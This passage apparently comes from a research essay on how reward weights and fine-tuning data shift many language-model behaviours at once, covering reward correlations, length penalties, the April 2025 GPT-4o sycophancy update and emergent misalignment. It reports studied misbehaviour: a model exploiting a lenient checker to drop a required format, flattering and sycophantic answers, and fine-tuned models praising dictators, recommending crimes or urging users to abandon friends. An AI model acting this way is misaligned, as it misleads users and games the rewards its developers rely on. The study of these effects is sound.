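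This happened when they trained a model on school mathematics problems. One reward was for correct answers, with a weight of 1, and the other was for correct answers in a required format, with a weight of 0.3. Early in training, almost every correct answer also had the right format, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98. If the checking program found no formatted answer, it accepted the last number in the response, so the model could drop the format and still earn the accuracy reward. Between steps 10 and 500, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO, both reached 0.86.

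As formatted answers became rarer, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50, which was below the limit. But the algorithm used a slow moving average of past correlations, which is very unlikely to have fallen below 0.55 before step 58. It therefore kept penalising the format after the correlation no longer justified it.

In the tool-calling experiments, whitening with three rewards raised the weighted training reward by 3.8% over GDPO, and the reward rose in all seven runs. Accuracy on new prompts did not improve. It was 0.438 with whitening and 0.446 with GDPO, a difference that could easily be chance. With four rewards, the training reward was 3.9% higher, but accuracy on new prompts was about 0.03 lower in the two runs that the researchers evaluated. Even the gains in training reward may not come from whitening, because the method also normalises over the whole batch, and the researchers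 did not test the two changes separately with three or four rewards. They recommend merging near-duplicate rewards, or at least not whitening them.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a milder correction for training medical models. It divides each reward's weight by one plus the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with the other rewards. Two exact duplicates each keep half their weight, so together they count as one reward. No weight can become negative. But because the method ignores the signs of the correlations, it also reduces the weights of rewards that pull in opposite directions, which is where the developer may most need both.

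Another approach is to concentrate each reward's advantage on the tokens most relevant to it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, whereas GRPO and GDPO apply one advantage to every token of a response. When a model writes a database query, for instance, most of the credit for format goes to the tags around the query, and most of the penalty for a wrong result goes to the faulty part of the query. Two rewards that agree on every whole response could then still change the model in different ways, which might restore an independent instrument. For the larger of two models, average accuracy across six sets of database questions rose from 71.6% with GDPO to 73.2%, but this doesn't establish that a developer could use the method to hit separate targets.

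### Interaction and dependence

When two rewards are only correlated, each weight changes both outcomes, and the developer can account for this by solving for the weights together. A solution exists even at a correlation of 0.96, although it moves the model further from the reference and requires more accurate estimates. When the rewards are nearly dependent, a fixed limit on that distance, or a sample too small to show how the rewards differ, can make the targets unreachable in practice.

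Exact dependence has no such solution. If every answer is either both polite and correct or neither, the share of polite answers always equals the share of correct ones, so no weights can give 60% polite and 50% correct answers. Normalising the rewards separately only rescales them, and whitening would require dividing by zero. The developer needs an instrument with a different effect, and which one will work depends on where the dependence comes from.

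Sometimes the model's responses differ but their scores don't reflect the difference. In the tool-calling experiments, the conditional format reward was 1 exactly when accuracy was above zero, so a badly formatted answer and a well-formatted one with the wrong function arguments got the same format reward if both scored zero for accuracy. Scoring format separately would distinguish them. In other cases, the reference model never produces one quality without the other. No finite reward can then separate the two, so the developer would have to supply example answers with only one of the qualities.

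## Side effects as uncounted targets

A developer who wants politeness to rise and correctness to stay at 50% has two targets, even though only one behaviour is supposed to change. Every other behaviour the developer wants to leave alone is also a target. If 12% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the developer doesn't want more, 12% is a target, or at least a ceiling. Nobody writes all of these targets down, because they include everything about the model that users would complain about if it changed.

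No developer could have a separate instrument for each of these targets, but many of the targets don't need one, because a single instrument can protect several behaviours at once and some behaviours need no protection.

### How many instruments the extra targets need

In the courtesy and detail example, raising the courtesy weight by 1.33 and lowering the detail weight by 0.67 made answers politer without changing their length. Suppose the developer now also wants to keep sycophancy the same. The table gives three possible rows for sycophancy in the effect matrix.

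| Effect of the courtesy weight on sycophancy | Effect of the detail weight on sycophancy | Change in sycophancy at the old solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the two weights have effects of 0.25 and 0.5 on sycophancy, it always changes half as much as length, so keeping length constant also keeps sycophancy constant. If the effects are 0.3 and 0, the developer can raise politeness while holding either length or sycophancy constant, but not both. If they are 0.5 and 0.25, sycophancy always changes half as much as politeness, so the developer can't use these weights to change one without the other. The developer needs a third instrument in the last two cases.

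A developer can change one behaviour while holding a group of others exactly constant only if the row for that behaviour is not a linear combination of the rows for the protected group. This requires at least one more instrument than the group has independent rows. Fifty protected behaviours that always move in proportion therefore count as one. But if a developer has 80 instruments and the protected behaviours respond to them in 80 independent ways, the developer can hold those behaviours constant only by leaving every instrument unchanged. This is an inference from the rank condition, not a published result about training.

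In practice, developers accept small changes in the behaviours they want to protect. Each behaviour only has to stay above a minimum or below a maximum, so the number of extra targets depends on how many behaviours training moves past those limits.

### The objection that most behaviours barely change

Perhaps that number is small, and a developer can ignore nearly everything that isn't on the list. The theory of reward weights gives this objection some support. Suppose training with a single weight, on politeness, reaches the best possible model and raises the share of polite answers to a prompt from 40% to 60%. The mix of answers within the polite group stays the same, as does the mix within the curt group. If 15% of polite answers and 10% of curt ones are sycophantic, sycophancy rises by only one percentage point, from 12% to 13%. A behaviour that is equally common in both groups doesn't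 change. No yes-or-no behaviour can change by more than 20 points, the amount by which politeness rose.

This limit may not hold in real training, which doesn't reach the best possible model and uses the same parameters for every prompt. *AuditBench* (2026) checked three models, each fine-tuned to show one odd trait, such as promoting itself. On four instruction-following tests, the models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. But a direct comparison with the original model turned up invented facts and off-topic tangents, which those tests did not measure.

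*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives much stronger evidence against the objection. It reports a search for data sets that bring out a chosen behaviour when a model is fine-tuned on them. Of the data sets found, 96% also brought out at least one other behaviour, and the average was four others. Three behaviours appeared with most data sets whatever the target. When those three are excluded, 84% of the data sets still had a side effect, and the average was 2.2. Ordinary training data may have fewer side effects than data from a search like this. Some of the effects also failed to reappear when the researchers retrained the model, so a developer can't always rely on a single measurement of a side effect. Learned associations between behaviours, described in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), are one source of such effects.

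The objection holds more for some behaviours than for others. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to an effect matrix for three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs instead of retraining it. After steering one behaviour, the researchers tested the model on all the others. Scores on reasoning tests typically moved by less than two percentage points. Scores for social behaviours such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgments, moved by more than ten points in Llama and about five in the other two models.

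Some of these cross-effects would be hard to guess. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting the text they had been given, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering against social bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen made things up. The entries of an effect matrix can therefore differ between models, even in sign, so a developer can't copy them from someone else's model.

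Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a larger table with 67 behaviours, also for three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering behaviour A could change B much more than steering B changed A. The covariance matrix for ideal reward weights is symmetric, which is one sign that results from activation steering may not carry over to training. They could forecast many of the side effects. A side effect's size depended mainly on which behaviour they steered, and they could predict its direction from the unsteered model's activations. A developer with forecasts like these would know which behaviours to test first.

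The objection is therefore mostly right about reasoning ability but mostly wrong about social behaviour. Small changes are also hard to detect. If a developer tests 1,000 answers from each of two models, a rise in sycophancy from 12% to 14% is within sampling error. Three changes to training could each cause a rise that small without being caught, and together raise sycophancy by six percentage points.

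### A length penalty and what else it changed

The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues clearly demonstrates side effects in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps per run, with four runs at each penalty strength λ (in points per hundred tokens), and averaged the results.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
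| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

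Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model says it is and how often it is right. Training without the penalty left it about the same, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning itself. At λ = 8, accuracy on open questions, stated confidence and both measures of calibration all changed by more than chance would explain. At λ = 4, only the change in length was clear. The TriviaQA figure of 41% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

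Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as pressure shifting from length to confidence. In their figures, though, accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. The model became badly overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often while its stated confidence stayed high.

Their explanation builds on earlier findings that models write longer answers when they are unsure, and that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones. A length penalty discourages hedging, and the reward model does not penalize its loss. They did not test directly whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. MMLU may have been unaffected because its questions need only a single letter as an answer, which cannot be shortened.

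Sycophancy, by contrast, did not change significantly in the training runs, as measured by the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure. There was a reason to expect a change. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people describing a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length might favour them. But abandoning a correct answer under pressure is a different behaviour from siding with someone in a quarrel, and the model already abandoned correct answers so often that there was little room for an increase.

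Compared with the runs without a penalty, the strongest penalty in the experiment shortened answers by only 17%, but accuracy on open questions fell by more than a quarter. This shows that a small intended change can have a large side effect. The experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of prompts, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

### Why a fixed test set can miss a side effect

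Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure reward bias substitution. A developer corrects one flaw in a reward, such as a preference for long answers, and the trained model changes in another unwanted way without getting better overall. Developers often check such a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers with the old and new rewards. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no check of this kind can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution.

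Suppose, for example, that a reward model adds up an answer's quality, confidence and length, but only quality matters. The developer removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the fixed test set, so the new reward no longer depends on length there, and the correction looks perfect. The effect in training, however, depends on how the features covary in the reference model's own answers. With β at 1 and each feature scaled to a variance of 1, removing length changes the average of every other feature by minus its covariance with length. The table shows the proof adapted to a case where shorter answers may be more confident.

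| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more confident ones |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in their reference model. Their rewards and test set are the same, so any score computed from these is the same too. Adding answers or features to the test set doesn't help tell the cases apart, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

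A developer can tell the cases apart by training one model on the old reward and one on the new, then comparing their averages for answer quality and for every feature that was supposed to stay the same. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the four results by these averages. They suggest a substitute that takes less compute than full training, which is to pick the highest-scoring of many responses under each reward. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two reference models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A result that shows no unintended changes covers only the features the developer measured.

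The developer can do the test without training if the fixed answers come from the reference model itself. The developer reweights those answers to estimate how the trained model would behave, as Khalifa and colleagues did to calculate their weights. These estimates become unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Averaged over five reward models, the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model it went from +0.07 to −0.14, so a tendency to score longer answers higher became a stronger tendency to score shorter ones higher. When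 they used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers, the chosen answers were slightly worse than before for two of the five reward models and slightly better for two others.

They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting rewards. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from their own tests. Twelve others reported that the trained model improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. Three of the twelve tracked length, and one of those also tracked refusals. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in a trained model's answers, where the side effect appeared in the length experiment. Many of these corrections may well work, but the published evidence doesn't show that any of them left other behaviours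 unchanged.

### Measuring side effects as distance

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) combine separate changes in many behaviours by treating each behaviour as a dimension of a space. They asked models to rewrite texts, then used fixed formulas to score the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length of the results, each from 0 to 1. Each request asks the model to move a text from its original position in this space to a goal, and the steering error is the distance between the goal and the rewritten text's position.

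They then split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested move. Orthogonality is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user asks for a text that is 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. The steering error is 0.32, miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

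That example is close to what Chang and colleagues found. They gave each model 2,048 requests, most of which named three of the four qualities. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing positions at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model they tested, which corresponds to moving at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but neither larger models nor more detailed instructions reduced the sideways movement much.

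When users asked only for harder text, models also made it more formal. Llama-3.3-70B's median error was 0.404 when users asked for difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when they asked for them to move in opposite directions. As with nearly dependent reward weights, separating two associated qualities is harder than moving them together.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reduce the error directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality while leaving the other unchanged. The table gives averages on new texts.

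| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| No training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward based on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward based on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward based on the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The reward based only on miscalibration directly tests the effect of omitting a target. It left out the quality that was meant to stay the same, and the share of sideways movement rose from 0.147 to 0.366. When the reward included that quality, the share was 0.160, so counting the extra target prevented most of the side effect.

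Training on the whole error cut miscalibration by more than two thirds but did not reduce orthogonality below its starting value. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because in 13% of cases the original model had copied the text unchanged, which avoids side effects but ignores the request. Chang and colleagues cite another improvement: after training, requests to move both qualities in opposite directions no longer caused more sideways movement than requests to move them together. That gap closed mostly because the easier requests, to move the qualities together, got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322, while the harder ones improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

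The newest models in this study, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and o3-mini, date from the first half of 2025, so later models may do better. The 2026 studies of activation steering and fine-tuning data don't repeat the rewriting test, but they find that side effects are still common when models are changed in these other ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An uncounted target has already caused problems in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down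 ratings of answers.

OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 2 on user ratings. With a weight of 0.3 on ratings, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. With a weight of 0.6, it raises the total by 0.2, even though the developer hasn't changed the primary reward.

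OpenAI had added an instrument, which should make it easier to hit a given set of targets. But a new instrument has its own effects on the model's behaviour, so the old weights are no longer right. To keep sycophancy where it was, OpenAI would have had to measure the new reward's effect on it and adjust the other weights to compensate.

None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy, and it had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of them still said that the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. One of the measures in such trials was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward drew on, so a good result on that measure was to be expected and gave little independent evidence that the model was better.

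OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, and calls its view of their combined effect an early assessment. It has published neither the reward weights nor a comparison that isolates the new reward, so readers can't tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and acknowledged that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have side effects.

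OpenAI's first repair used an instrument outside training. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery while it prepared to restore the earlier version. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with personality, reliability or deception to block a release.

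## Behaviours that change together under fine-tuning

If training a model to be honest about medicine also makes it more honest about law and money, the developer gets three improvements from one instrument. This is the best reply to a pessimistic reading of Tinbergen's rule. The rule requires several instruments to hit several exact, freely chosen targets, but a developer who just wants every behaviour to improve needs only one instrument if all its effects go in the wanted direction.

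Two behaviours are coupled when training one into a model brings out the other. A single training signal can then change both, but it can't change one without the other. If honesty in answering questions is coupled with honesty in role-play, for example, the signal can't make a model more honest when it answers questions without also making it more honest when it plays a villain in a story. A coupling helps if the developer wants both changes.

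### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known coupling in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that after 6,000 such examples, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

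Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which did not make them broadly misaligned. In another control, they kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flaws were the same, so the link between flawed code and broad misalignment must depend on the context in which the model learns to write the code.

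Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but cites evidence that its measured size changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

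Couplings can also help the developer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the harmful and harmless responses. When the lengths were matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. A developer who relies on a small data set to repair a model should therefore check which property of the data causes the recovery.

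### Settings that act as one instrument

Adjusting the training process might let a developer teach a model a behaviour in one field without it spreading to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured the share of unsafe answers in that field and in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They did the same with sycophantic answers.

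For each pair of fields, the results lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(share in the other field) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(share in the training field).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. For medicine and home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation on this scale. The line was much the same for different models.

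Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the size of the data set and several other settings. These changes mostly moved the models along the same line, so for these two outcomes the settings act as a single instrument, though a developer might count each one separately. A lower learning rate reduced unsafe advice about repairs mainly by making the model learn less of the medical lesson. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

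Choosing which layers to train did provide another instrument. In the medicine and repairs example, the slope β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If 2% of answers in each field are unsafe at the start and training raises the share in medicine to 80%, the share in repairs rises to 41% with a slope of 0.63 and to 16% with a slope of 0.37. Training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first in 48 of 50 comparisons.

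This instrument did not work for sycophancy. Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the model became about as sycophantic in new fields as in the one it was trained on. That suits a developer who wants to reduce sycophancy everywhere, but not one who wants to change it in a single field. The lines are also less reliable for models left out of the fit, for which they explained a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% in unsafe advice.

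### Warmth, accuracy and sycophancy

Many companies want their models to be warm, whereas no careful developer would deliberately train a product to give unsafe advice or write insecure code. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

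The warm models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, so the warm models were more sycophantic as well as less accurate.

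Standard tests showed little sign of the increase in errors. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

To check whether any change of style would increase errors as warm training did, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. If effects were linear and the two changes of style were equal and opposite, cold training would have reduced errors by as much as warm training increased them. Llama-70b did improve somewhat, but Qwen-32b and GPT-4o changed little. The entry for warmth in the effect matrix may therefore depend on whether a developer adds or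 removes warmth. The comparison is imperfect because the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so warmth and evasion occur together in the text models learn from. They suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but have not tested this. Those examples would be a data source with a different ratio of warmth to accuracy, which the rule requires. They also point out that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than theirs. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

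### Couplings made from documents

If warmth and evasion are coupled because of the text a model was trained on, different text should produce different couplings. *Behavioral Couplings* tested this. Researchers at KAIST and IBM invented three characters, each with two unrelated traits, and had a language model write 1,000 documents about each character, in styles such as encyclopedia entries, news reports and extracts from novels. They trained models to predict these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the traits.

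For example, documents described Ducky as a character who explains science like a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends. The question-and-answer data contained only science explanations in that style. After both stages of training, the model also began urging users to give up their human friends.

Across the three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the trait missing from the fine-tuning data appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions designed to bring it out. It appeared in none of the responses when the researchers skipped either the documents or the fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 responses to ten questions, and two other judge models gave consistent results. The table shows further tests on Qwen3.5-9B, all after training on the documents.

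| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trait | Loves owls | Loves quantum mechanics | Explains science like a rubber duck |
| Second trait | Loves acacia trees | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages human friendships |
| Second trait after fine-tuning on something similar to the first | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 4% (Mickey Mouse), 0% (a teacher) |
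| Second trait when a prompt asks for the first, without fine-tuning | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| First trait after fine-tuning on the second | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Third trait after fine-tuning on the first | 100% (favourite city is Gumi) | 71% (wants a Dyson sphere around Polaris) | 64% (recommends whisky for classmates) |

The couplings were selective. Fine-tuning the Quanquer model to love chemistry instead of quantum mechanics made it express a wish to conquer humanity in only 10% of responses. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model in many ways without discovering such a coupling. The evidence is weaker for Acaciawl because the instructions for writing its documents, unlike those for the other two characters, specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

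Couplings also formed chains. For the last row of the table, the researchers added documents that linked the second trait to a third. For example, some linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky as a present. The researchers used a judge model to check that none of the 8,098 documents described the first and third traits together, so a developer who searched the training data for text mentioning both rubber ducks and whisky would have found nothing. Fine-tuning on the first trait still brought out the third.

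Ducky's coupling worked in only one direction. Training the model to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck, possibly because the training answers were written in an ordinary style. So when a model is fine-tuned on examples, the effect of training one behaviour on a second need not equal the effect of training the second on the first, although the two effects are equal for ideal reward weights.

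These experiments imply that earlier training sets the effect matrix for later training. The same fine-tuning data had a different effect on friendship advice when the model had already been trained on documents about Ducky. Those documents alone left both traits at or near zero, so a test at that point would have shown no change. A developer can therefore design the matrix as well as choose the instruments. With suitable documents, they could make several wanted behaviours move together and need fewer instruments later.

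Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) attempt this with model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between the initial training on text and later fine-tuning. They train the model on documents that describe the desired behaviour, so that it draws the intended general lesson from later, narrower examples. *Behavioral Couplings* cites their work as showing that this can help. The Ducky experiment used the same kind of training, so an accidental link in documents chosen for a good purpose could spread in the same way.

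A developer can also remove a coupling. Before fine-tuning on the first trait, the KAIST and IBM researchers trained the model against responses that showed the second trait. The first trait still appeared after fine-tuning, and the second stayed at 0% for all three characters. To do this, a developer must know which behaviour to remove. It is unclear how strong such couplings are in ordinary models, because descriptions of a single character made up half the text in this stage but would be a tiny fraction of a normal training set.

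### The persona account

Two traits of an invented character are linked only by the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a wider explanation of couplings that fits this. To predict text, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds speak and act. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer, so the model also acquires other traits such a character would have.

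A made-up calculation shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer inserts a security flaw 50% of the time, and an honest one does so by mistake 1% of the time. After one flawed example, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice to 34%, and after two, to 96%. But if the user asked for flawed code, honest and malicious programmers are equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at 1%. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example matches Betley and colleagues' security-course control.

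The account also suggests a way to stop the behaviours from changing together. Developers using inoculation prompting rewrite the training prompts to explicitly request the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned. The prompts and the answers are therefore instruments with different effects, even though they belong to the same training examples.

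In terms of Tinbergen's rule, a persona is like total demand in the example of government spending and the money supply, because different instruments act through it. Training examples that affect behaviour only by changing the persona change the target behaviours in the same proportions, however different the examples look.

Several experiments have looked for such a funnel inside models. Researchers can identify and then strengthen or weaken a model's features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that the feature that best pushed a normal model towards misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that certain features are weaker in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of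 them restores good behaviour.

Intervening during training gives better evidence that personas cause the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of persona directions in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. If removing such directions works more widely, developers could use it as another instrument for training a narrow behaviour without the broad one.

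Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained a more mixed result in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models misaligned up to 62% of the time, and the researchers traced such features to human-written text. Fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. A bad character in the training data apparently doesn't reliably cause misalignment unless the format connects that character with the assistant.

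Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account more directly. They found that misalignment was greatest on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data, and decreased with distance from that data, whereas a model that had simply become an evil character should behave badly on all kinds of prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73. In a comparison on four models, the correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 when the researchers told the original models to act evil.

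Format also mattered, as training data written as code caused about half as much misalignment on average as the same content written as advice or conversation. The result hardest to reconcile with a single persona came from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the main direction associated with its misalignment reduced this to 1.3%. But removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code increased it to 15.3%, so an instrument that corrects one kind of misalignment can evidently worsen another.

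These findings count against a complete switch to one evil character, but not against a weaker version in which training changes the assistant's character more in some contexts than in others. According to both accounts, much of the coupling exists in the model before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that they could use activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer may therefore be able to estimate some of the effect matrix before training, even without knowing why the behaviours are coupled.

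### Sycophancy and justified changes of mind

A model should keep its answer when a user merely objects, but change it when the user supplies good evidence. These two goals are hard to separate because both involve deciding whether to revise an answer after the user replies. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured them separately in four models. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. If its first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one.

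Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when shown evidence, averaged over four sets of questions. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. All four models corrected fewer answers when the same evidence appeared as the user's own opinion.

The researchers then used preference data to train the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in yielding to pressure, which should fall, and the second is the change in updating on a reference note, which should rise. The column of sums gives the changes that a linear effect matrix would predict for training on both kinds of data.

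| Questions | Pressure data only | Evidence data only | Sum of the two | Both kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6, +0.1 | +20.7, +7.8 | −5.9, +7.9 | −20.8, +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9, +9.6 | −26.4, +11.5 | −68.3, +21.1 | −46.9, +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9, −53.7 | +4.2, −12.5 | −28.7, −66.2 | −26.4, +0.9 |
| AQuA (numerical reasoning) | −25.9, −18.3 | +11.7, +15.0 | −14.2, −3.3 | +11.1, +7.3 |

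On fact checking, training only to resist pressure cut yielding by about 33 points but also cut justified updating by about 54. The evidence data also reduced updating when used alone, yet combining the two data sets left updating 0.9 points above its starting level. This was 67 points higher than the linear prediction, which adds up the data sets' separate effects. On numerical reasoning, yielding was predicted to fall by 14 points but rose by 11. A developer therefore can't choose a mixture of these data sets this way, and has to test the mixture itself.

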